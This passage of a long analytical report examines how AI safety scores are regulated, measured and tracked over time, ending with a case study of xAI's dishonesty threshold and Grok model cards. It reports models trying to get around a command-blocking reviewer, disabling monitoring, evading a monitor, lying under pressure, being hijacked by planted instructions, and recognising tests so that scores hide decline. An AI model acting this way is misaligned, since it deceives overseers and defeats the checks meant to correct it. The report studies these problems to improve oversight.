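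The term "substantially modified" leaves another gap, because each developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a change is large enough to require a new report. The law allows a developer to compare each update only with the previous one, in which case a series of small updates may never lead to a new report. It also allows a developer to count all changes since its last report, as Anthropic's old retesting rule did, which would make a new report much more likely.

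The Illinois General Assembly also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Four summaries a year could become a useful series, but they don't have to include any fixed measure. The summaries are also exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so only officials could notice a trend.

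When a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, Google DeepMind would have had to explain why it removed the comparison with twice the earlier rate of research, if the change counted as material. Outsiders could use these publications to trace the main changes to a threshold over several years, though probably not every minor rewording.

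### Annual audits

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

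This audit checks compliance, so if a safeguard gets worse every quarter but stays inside the developer's own limits, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. But the law requires a developer to comply with its framework, so the auditor would also have to check any rule about trends in that framework. A developer could therefore make slow decline part of the audit by writing a fixed baseline and a response to a worsening trend into its framework. Companies have a reason not to add such rules, because they would take on a legal duty that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids.

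Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2029, the state will publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about these incidents. Incident counts are lagging indicators, and there will hopefully be very few incidents to count. Because the state combines the companies' figures, readers won't be able to follow a decline at a single company.

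### The European code

In the European Union, a developer of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks. They also commit to report on each model, monitor it after release and update the report, generally at least every six months for their most capable models.

The code's requirement for an up-to-date assessment is better suited to finding slow decline than a single report at release, because the AI Office should receive several assessments of the same model. A safeguard that weakens after release could appear in a later one. But the code doesn't require a continuous series of results on a fixed test. If a developer changes its test without linking the old results to the new ones, the AI Office can't tell how much of a change in score comes from the model.

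### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and after release
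- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The first layer covers behaviour as well as capabilities and continues after release, so in principle it is broader than most of the twelve frameworks. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A traffic-light indicator that turns amber at the right reading would pass that test, even if the model had been getting worse for a long time while the indicator stayed green.

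The accord doesn't require companies to publish any figures, whether current or over time. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so audits may not be comparable between companies, or between years at the same company. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. They could agree on a common test and keep it unchanged for several years, but the accord doesn't require them to.

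## When is a change in an AI safety score a real change?

A reactor scram in 2025 is the same kind of event as one in 2005, so the NRC can put both on one chart. An AI safety score depends on the model, but also on the prompts, the instructions that come with them, and the grader, usually another model that decides whether an answer was harmful. Developers change all of these, so when a score changes between releases, someone has to work out whether the model's safety changed too.

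### Few releases, and not always a series

A developer that tests only at release, with four major releases a year, needs more than six years to collect the 25 samples in Shewhart's rule of thumb. The releases also may not form a single series. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company released its flagship model, Astra, on 3 September 2026 and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. On a set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3%, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. Plotted in order of release, these scores would show a steep decline even though OpenAI had only added cheaper models to its range. Each product line therefore needs its own chart, which leaves fewer readings on each. It is also unclear which models belong to the same line, because OpenAI compares both Astra and GPT-6 Sol with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

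With so few readings, a control chart can accumulate little evidence, so the developer has to learn more from each comparison. The simplest aid is a 95% confidence interval, which is the reading plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. GPT-5.5 refused 57.0% of jailbreaks about hacking (interval 51.9% to 62.1%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals mostly overlap, so the two-point gain is no evidence of improvement.

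### Prompts that resemble each other

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that prompts are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how wrong the formula can be when prompts come in groups. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of the questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error was about three times as large, so the test carries about as much information as 1,030 independent questions.

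Safety tests often include many variants of one scenario, because variants are easy to produce. For example, Anthropic had a suite that tested whether a model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes the suite as many similar variants of those three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Suppose a developer writes 100 harmful requests and rewords each in ten ways to get 1,000 prompts. If the results for two versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

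1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The test then gives about as much information as 180 independent prompts. For a failure rate near 5%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.7, and a developer that uses the smaller figure will get many false alarms. Adding new requests reduces the standard error, but adding more rewordings of existing ones hardly helps.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, and asking repeatedly reduces that part of the noise. In one of Miller's examples, where the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third. More repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds in total, because the choice of questions still adds variance. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this changes the behaviour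 being tested and can even increase the variance.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Some prompts are harder to refuse than others for almost every model, so if two models get different prompts, one may get the harder set by chance. Giving both models the same prompts lets the analyst compare them prompt by prompt, which cancels out much of this noise. In the invented example below, an old and a new model receive the same 1,000 harmful prompts.

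| | New model answers | New model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Old model refuses | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The failure rate has risen from 5% to 7%. For an analyst who sees only those two percentages, the difference has a standard error of 1.06 percentage points, by the same formula as for successive releases. The rise is 1.9 standard errors, just too small for the usual test of significance. An analyst with the whole table can give each prompt a score of +1 if only the new model answers it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is 0.02, the same two points. Its variance per prompt is

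(30 + 10)/1000 − 0.02² = 0.0396

and its standard error is √(0.0396/1000), or 0.63 points. The rise is now 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real change. Without pairing, the analyst would need about 2,800 prompts per model for the same precision.

Miller recommends pairing wherever practical, and his example understates the benefit. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, the variance in that example falls from 1/6 to 1/12, not to 1/9 as he writes. A test would therefore need about 727 questions to detect a three-point difference, not the 969 he estimates.

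OpenAI used pairing to compare very rare events. It had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each continue the same 54,218 past internal coding tasks from the same points. A monitoring model flagged seriously misaligned behaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra. That difference is nearly four standard errors. A test with 1,000 tasks would have produced only about one flag per model. When OpenAI later repeated the test on 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0.131%, compared with 0.135% the first time, so the measurement seems stable.

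Pairing requires running both models on the same prompts, and prompts that a developer uses for years may end up in its training data. The developer can avoid this by writing new prompts for each release and running the old models on them too. It then has to keep the old models usable, including the first one if that is the fixed baseline. OpenAI reruns older models, but it uses their latest versions, which may differ from the ones it launched. This is another moving baseline, because if an older model has become less safe since its launch, the new one will look better by comparison.

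### When the test changes

Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model blocks commands that it judges unsafe. OpenAI tested what models do after such a block, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published results from a slightly updated version of the test, in which the same model did so in 7.3% of runs. Chance alone could explain the gap if each version of the test was run fewer than about 840 times. But if a new model had scored 7.3% on the updated test and been compared with the old 5%, it would have seemed almost 50% worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

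OpenAI linked the two versions by running both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on the new one. Astra made no attempt to bypass the block on either version, so adding 2.3 points to every old score would be wrong. Multiplying by about 1.5 fits both models. One model would not have been enough to choose between these conversions, so it is better to link versions with several models, including some that score well and some that score badly.

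A change in the grader can also change the score. For the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI expanded its monitor's list of misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11, and a longer list tends to produce more flags for the same behaviour. The two models can still be compared fairly because OpenAI used the same monitor for both, but their flag rates can't be compared fairly with those in older system cards.

If the developer has stored the old answers, it can regrade them with the new grader and see how much of a change comes from the grading. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of finding information on the web. A better detector found three more answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. Anthropic marked those three wrong without rerunning the test, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. This was a test of capability, but the same method works for refusals. It doesn't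 work if the prompts or the model's tools have changed, because the old answers then belong to a different test.

The system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model before the user's first message, can make a larger difference. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces for outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of tasks, but in only 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. Astra did so in 3.4% of tasks without the policy and 3.0% with it. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is therefore 15.4 points without the policy and 5 points with it. OpenAI published both sets of figures, so later readers can compare models tested under the same instructions.

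Some score changes result from mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because of a misconfiguration, and xAI's refusal tests also contained an error.

### Scores near 0 or 100%

Claude Opus 4.5 responded properly to 99.78% of harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on its system card. It therefore failed on about two requests in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of noticing that this failure rate had doubled, a developer would need to test each model on about 10,700 prompts, or somewhat fewer if both models were given the same prompts.

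Developers often retire a test once models score near the maximum, as OpenAI did with two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. This makes sense for measuring progress, but developers should keep running the test to detect decline, because the score has plenty of room to fall. They also need a harder test, since a weakening safeguard will probably fail on hard prompts before easy ones.

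The harder tests have their own bias. They tend to favor newer models because developers often build them from the failures of existing ones. OpenAI says it built its main set of challenging conversations this way. Suppose two models each answer 5% of all harmful prompts, and half of those prompts are the same for both. On a test made up only of the older model's failures, the older model fails every time and the newer one half the time, although they are equally safe. A new release can therefore look safer on such a test when its weaknesses are only different.

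A score of zero failures also needs a confidence interval. If a model never misbehaves in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

### Tests that leak into training

A developer can unintentionally inflate a model's score by training it on test prompts. This can happen when somebody publishes the prompts and they end up in later training data. It can also happen through ordinary good practice. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests and then work to improve the scores.

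OpenAI checks for a related problem in its jailbreak tests. It trains its models against attacks that other models generate, and a model might learn to resist only that kind of attack. Half the prompts in each test therefore come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. Some of its other tests date from after Astra's training, so Astra could not have trained on them.

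Over a longer series, a developer can keep a fixed subset of its test prompts secret. It might write 2,000 prompts and choose 500 at random that nobody may use for training or for choosing between versions of a model. Because the choice was random, a model that has not trained on the other 1,500 should have about the same failure rate on both parts. If it later fails 2% of the open prompts and 5% of the secret ones, the gap is 2.9 standard errors, and the developer should suspect that the open prompts have leaked into training. The developer should use the secret subset sparingly, because repeatedly adjusting a model until its secret score improves is an indirect way of training on it.

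### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes contains remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". Researchers measure awareness by having another model search for such remarks.

In work published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied how OpenAI's model o3 came to notice when its alignment was being tested. They compared versions saved during one stretch of training that aimed only to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on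 tests of ability. In the finished o3, this awareness affected how often the model misbehaved.

OpenAI reports newer measurements for Astra. The figures in the table can be compared only within a row, because the tests and graders differ.

| Where researchers looked for awareness | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests during o3's training | 2% (start) | 20.6% (end) |
| Apollo Research's tests in 2026 | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% (Astra) |
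| Replayed coding tasks at OpenAI | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% (Astra) |

Rising awareness can hide a slow decline. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of test cases when it doesn't recognise the test and in 2% when it does. With awareness at 2%, the measured rate is

0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 2% = 9.8%

Now suppose awareness rises to 20.6% while the model's behaviour when unaware worsens from 10% to 12%. The measured rate becomes

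0.794 × 12% + 0.206 × 2% = 9.9%

The score has barely moved, although the model misbehaves a fifth more often when it thinks the situation is real. Awareness of being tested can also make a model score worse, because it may be more careless in what it thinks is a toy environment than it would be in real use.

One remedy is to exclude cases where the model showed awareness of being tested. When OpenAI did this for the replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. That is reassuring, but this method excludes only cases where the model puts its awareness into words. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that rates of awareness are significant and that awareness is "not always verbalized". For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that awareness seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour, but it considers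 the trend worth watching.

A fall in a model's measured awareness of oversight or grading is ambiguous. In a test that gave o3 a chance to falsify records, the share of runs with reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and the model's release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. A simple keyword search would have measured such reasoning poorly, because o3 increasingly used odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work.

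Developers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI had a judge model compare each real coding session to its replay with Astra and pick the real one. The judge picked the replay 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Where realistic tests aren't possible, a low failure rate from a model that is often aware of being tested should count as missing data, not a good result. Apollo took roughly this view of its own tests of Astra. Anthropic withheld the full results of the three-scenario suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised all three scenarios. That was honest, but it left a gap in a series that earlier system cards had reported.

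### Changes between releases

A provider can change a model without changing its name. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), the provider may train the model further, alter its system prompt or use quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. A test at release can't detect changes made afterwards.

Each day, developers can score a sample of real conversations or send the same set of harmful probe prompts to the live system. Fixed probes are unaffected by changes in what users ask for, while sampled conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra with tools, rather than a sample, for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing resources. A falling rate of flags could still mean that a model had become better at evading the monitor, as Astra sometimes did when OpenAI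 instructed it to try.

Outsiders can usually reach a model only through an API, the interface through which software sends it requests. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether an API still serves the same model. *You've Changed* (2025) measures psycholinguistic features (traits of wording) in the generated text and compares earlier and later samples with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each feature, the test finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions and calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if nothing had changed.

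*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a more sensitive signal: the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A small change to the model shifts these probabilities even when the visible text stays the same. The method requests a single token of output at a time and compares the average log probabilities with earlier ones. It detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods, but it works only if the API returns the probabilities.

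Other methods compare an API with a trusted copy of the model that the provider says it serves. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of text from the two. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only one response per prompt from the API. It calculates how probable each response would be under the trusted copy and counts the very improbable ones. An auditor needs the copy, so these methods suit models that developers publish for download.

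All these tests show that something has changed, not that safety has become worse. New server software can alter a model's outputs even when the model is unchanged, so *API-TAIL* sets its limits using a range of legitimate server settings. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the safety tests. Anyone who checks an API daily should also use an anytime-valid test.

### Faults that Anthropic's evaluations missed

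Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. In late August, a misconfiguration caused occasional errors such as Thai characters in English answers, and a separate update exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

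Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and had fixed most of the problems by mid-September. Its evaluations did not show what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic admits that it also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms.

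Most tests would have missed the fault anyway because it affected such a small share of traffic. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and ruins them all, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.8 points, about one standard error for a test with 1,000 prompts and a rate near 5%. Yet the harm was concentrated on some users, because conversations that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Separate figures for each group of servers would have shown the fault much more clearly than an overall average.

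Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users. A similar episode followed in March and April 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces to three changes in its coding product:

- a lower default for how long the model reasons before it answers
- a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning
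- an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short

Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. The company had tested the new instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

Both accounts concern the quality of answers, not safety, and both investigations began with user complaints. A fault that weakened a model's refusals would probably bring fewer complaints, because people who ask for harmful help have no reason to report that they got it. Developers therefore have to look for such faults by running their own probe prompts on their live servers.

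## Have AI safety indicators worsened while still counting as acceptable?

Developers rarely publish both a numerical limit for a model's behaviour and enough scores to compare with it. xAI did so from August 2025 to June 2026, and its documents are the closest real match to the worked series. One safety score got worse while staying just within its limit. Two other models exceeded the same limit, and xAI released them anyway.

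### A limit on lying

xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model in its risk management framework of 20 August 2025. One was the limit of 1 in 20 answered queries about restricted biology and chemistry. The other was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a public test that uses 1,000 questions to measure whether a model lies under pressure. The company's reasoning was that a tendency to deceive could make it more likely that people lose control of an AI system.

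xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tests whether the model lies. xAI puts the model in a situation where it would benefit from lying, asks in a separate setting what it believes, and compares the two answers. xAI counts the answer under pressure as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them.

If the model has no consistent belief about a question, its answer can't count as a lie, but the question still counts in the total. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and lies on 430 of those. If a later version has consistent beliefs on only 600 questions and lies on the same share of them, its dishonesty rate falls from 43% to 32%, although it is no more honest. The cards give only the final rate, so an outsider can't check for this.

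Grok 4 scored 43%, only seven percentage points below the limit. xAI had released the model by mid-July without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported at the time in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The later card has the same date as the framework, so the first score appeared together with the limit.

### From 43% to 49%

The next main model, Grok 4.1, scored 49% when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it answered directly, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on 17 November. Both scores were within the limit.

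The standard error of the difference between 43% and 49% is

√( 0.43 × 0.57/1000 + 0.49 × 0.51/1000 ) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The six-point rise is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. xAI rounded both scores to whole percentages, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.1. Because both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison would probably have been more precise, but that requires the results for each question. The rise to 46% for direct answers is less than 1.5 standard errors and could easily be noise.

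The 49% score has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it is not statistically distinguishable from the 50% limit. A model with a true rate of 51% would pass this test about a quarter of the time. The evidence that Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on MASK is much stronger than the evidence that Grok 4.1 met the limit.

xAI did print the two models' scores side by side, which is more than many developers do. But it also wrote that training the model to be honest reduces the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies. That can be true if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with a version of itself that lacked the training. The card doesn't include a score for such a version, and a reader who skipped the table would probably conclude that Grok had become more honest since August.

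### Two models over the limit

On 26 August 2025, six days after the date on the framework, xAI published a card for a cheaper model for programmers. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, about 15 standard errors above the limit. xAI said the result posed no serious concern because it intended the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because the training teaches the model to answer all requests except those with a clear intent to do something prohibited.

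*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the 50% threshold "comically bad" and notes that xAI never directly acknowledged exceeding it. It also questions why a model for coding agents should be exempt from a limit meant to prevent loss of control. The question seems fair, since a coding agent can run commands and change files, while a chatbot mostly produces text.

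Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper general model that customers can run with or without reasoning, followed in September. It scored 47% with reasoning and 63% without, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). xAI noted that turning reasoning off noticeably raised dishonesty and advised developers who care about truthfulness to leave reasoning on. The card concludes that the model presents a low risk overall and doesn't mention the limit.

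xAI's limit applied to "system deployment", with no exception for coding models or for a second mode of the same model. The releases could still be defended as a judgement the framework permits, because the December 2025 edition allows for cases in which the expected benefits of a release outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. But NASA's managers formally waived their launch constraint before each flight, whereas xAI published no waiver for either model and argued only that one of the scores didn't matter.

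### What three sentences in the prompt can do

A model's system prompt affects its MASK score much more than the step from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1 did. Grok 4's system prompt included an instruction to be honest. The prompt xAI deployed with Grok 4 Fast did not, although xAI states elsewhere in the same card that it did. When xAI added three sentences asking the model to answer truthfully and correct false information, the dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning on, but only from 63% to 54% with reasoning off, which is still over the limit.

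Whether Grok 4 Fast was less honest than Grok 4 depends on which figures one compares. As deployed, the dishonesty rate rose from 43% to 47%, a difference of 1.8 standard errors. When both models were instructed to be honest, it fell from 43% to 21%.

This makes the rise to 49% harder to interpret. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, but the card doesn't specify whether that prompt included an instruction to be honest. If it didn't, the change may come from the prompt rather than the model. The difference matters a lot to engineers, who can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, but the result is the same for users because they get the model and its prompt together.

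### Tests without a limit

xAI also published scores on tests for which it never set a limit. Sycophancy is the tendency to give up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. AgentHarm gives the model tools and asks it to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack the model with planted instructions, for example to make it send out private data. Where the table has two figures, the first is with reasoning and the second without.

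| Indicator (lower is better) | Grok 4, Aug 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, Sept 2025 | Grok 4.1, Nov 2025 | Grok 4.20, Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK | 43% | 47%, 63% | 49%, 46% | 27% (modified test) |
| Sycophancy | 7% | 10%, 13% | 19%, 23% | 4% |
| Harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm) | 14% | 8%, 10% | 14%, 4% | 30% |
| Successful hijacking (AgentDojo) | 2% | 0%, 3% | 5%, 1% | 33% |

The last column comes from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and is for the model working as a single agent. Dishonesty and sycophancy rose until November and then fell. Scores on the two agent tests stayed low until November and then got much worse.

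The cards don't give the number of agent tasks, but the jumps are too large to be noise on a test of any reasonable size. With only 100 independent tasks, the rise from 14% to 30% would be 2.8 standard errors and the rise from 5% to 33% would be 5.4. The test may have changed instead. For example, xAI gave Grok 4.20 access to its internal tools, and the label on the AgentHarm score changed from "answer rate" to "violation rate".

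The hijacking result had a precedent. Grok Code Fast 1 had scored 26.9% on AgentDojo the previous August.

xAI's political bias score rose too. It measures whether a model's tone favours one side when a question is asked in two opposite ways, on a scale where 0 is no bias and 1 is significant bias in every pair. Grok 4 scored 0.36, and Grok 4 Fast a month later scored 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without. The measure is missing from the cards for Grok 4.1 and 4.20, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the problem was fixed.

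### The same words for 2% and 27%

Without a numerical limit, readers depend on the developer's description of a score, and the same description can be applied to very different scores. In the Grok 4 card, xAI wrote that it could "observe robustness to prompt injections with the mitigation" when the hijacking rate was 2%. It used the same sentence in the Grok Code Fast 1 card, where the rate was 26.9%.

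This happened again in the later cards. In November, xAI wrote that safety training had greatly improved its system's adversarial robustness, when the rate was at most 5%. It repeated the sentence in April, when the rate was 33%. In both cards, xAI also wrote that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm. That was true at 14% and at 30%, and it would remain true at any rate below 50%.

These sentences probably survived because somebody used the old card as a template, so nobody need have intended to mislead. But the effect is the same as rating the indicator acceptable under a very generous threshold, because the number can grow more than tenfold before the wording has to change. The tables did at least include the numbers, so a careful reader could compare them across cards.

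### Which scores appeared beside an earlier model

The Grok 4.20 card gives an earlier model's scores for only some indicators. The table with dishonesty and sycophancy includes Grok 4 but not Grok 4.1. The table with AgentHarm and AgentDojo includes no earlier model, so readers had to open another document to compare those two scores, which had worsened the most.

The evidence is against reading this as concealment. In the Grok 4.1 card, which has the same layout, the scores that had worsened appear beside Grok 4's, and the agent scores shown without a comparison were roughly unchanged. Leaving Grok 4.1 out of the later table also didn't make Grok 4.20 look better, because sycophancy had fallen much further from Grok 4.1's 19% than from Grok 4's 7%.

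A third table in the April card compares all three models on an automated audit, in which an AI system builds scenarios that pressure the model to misbehave. xAI based the audit on a tool from 2026, so it must have gone back and tested the older models.

| Share of audit scenarios in which the model | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps with misuse in a chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
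| helps with misuse as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| helps when its system prompt encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| confirms a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| works against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |

This is better evidence than the scores from separate cards because the models underwent the same audit. It suggests that Grok 4.1 was worse than Grok 4 in several respects, although the number of scenarios isn't given. The comparison appeared nearly five months after the Grok 4.1 card, when a successor was already available.

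Only the third row gets worse at both steps. xAI calls this a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better, and thinks the same training may explain the improvement on MASK. If so, one change improved one safety indicator and worsened another. The training may also have contributed to the hijacking score, since a model that follows instructions more readily could be easier to hijack, but xAI doesn't suggest this.

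### An error that looked like a decline

xAI reported that Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast answered 0% of plainly harmful requests, while Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without. These results aren't directly comparable because xAI had found a mistake in its earlier tests. The test set contained several thousand prompts in six languages, but the earlier runs had used only the English ones.

xAI disclosed this in the Grok 4.1 card and warned that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones. It deserves credit for that, because the correction made its newest model look worse. It could have gone one step further and rerun Grok 4 in all six languages. Without that figure, nobody can say how much of the rise came from the extra languages and how much from the model. Grok 4.20 was back to 0% on what xAI describes as the full multilingual set.

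The other numerical limit, on restricted biology and chemistry, is even harder to track. The Grok 4.1 card reports that an input filter missed 3% of biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. When an attacker added a prompt injection, the filter missed 20% of biology requests and 12% of chemistry requests. These rates can't be compared directly with the 5% limit, which applied to questions the system answers, because the model may refuse a question that the filter misses. xAI also never specified whether the limit covered attacks. In the April card, xAI repeated that the filter stops almost all direct requests but left out the figures.

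### The numbers leave the framework

xAI kept both limits when it revised the framework in December 2025, and repeated a plan to add thresholds for other benchmarks. The version in force since 30 June 2026 has none. xAI now promises to apply acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" to each risk, without giving a value for the criteria or the margin.

The new text is stricter in some ways. It makes an acceptable result a precondition for public release and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, with smaller ones possible after a model update or a serious incident. The timing doesn't suggest that xAI changed the text to avoid a bad score, since the latest MASK result was 27%, well inside the limit. But outsiders could use the old framework to say that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed, and they can't make that kind of judgment with the new one.

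In its August 2026 card for Grok 4.6, xAI reports that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is below the safety thresholds in the company's framework. That may well be true, but the public version of the framework doesn't contain a threshold to check it against.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and describes the rate as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". The rate comes from MASK-Rectified, a new version of the MASK test that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

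On that version, the old limit of 50% would have been useless, because Grok 4.5's rate could have grown about 75-fold before reaching it. A developer that changes how it grades a test has to reset the limit too, or the acceptable range can become so wide that no plausible decline would fall outside it.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) appeared a month later and puts the two models side by side on nearly every safety test.

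| Indicator (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Failures on self-harm prompts | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Harmful answers to the company's standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |

Dishonesty nearly tripled, but from a very low level. If the test still has about 1,000 questions, the rise is about 2.4 standard errors. The self-harm result is weaker evidence, because a difference that small would be statistically significant only if each model were tested on at least about 4,400 prompts. The StrongREJECT rise would be 1.8 standard errors if the test had 300 prompts and 3.3 if it had 1,000.

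The improvement on standard jailbreaks is more convincing. A rate of 0.04% requires at least one failure and therefore at least roughly 2,200 attempts. With that many attempts per model, the fall from 0.73% to 0.04% is more than three standard errors. However, SpaceXAI may have copied Grok 4.5's old score instead of running the model again on the current attacks. The company continuously updates this set of attacks, yet the 0.73% is identical to the figure in the Grok 4.5 card.

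Grok 4.6 also refused more requests about biological and chemical weapons than Grok 4.5 did, reaching 100% on both of the company's tests. Neither card reports results for AgentHarm or AgentDojo, the two tests that most needed a follow-up after scores of 30% and 33% in April.

### How much do these scores say about danger?

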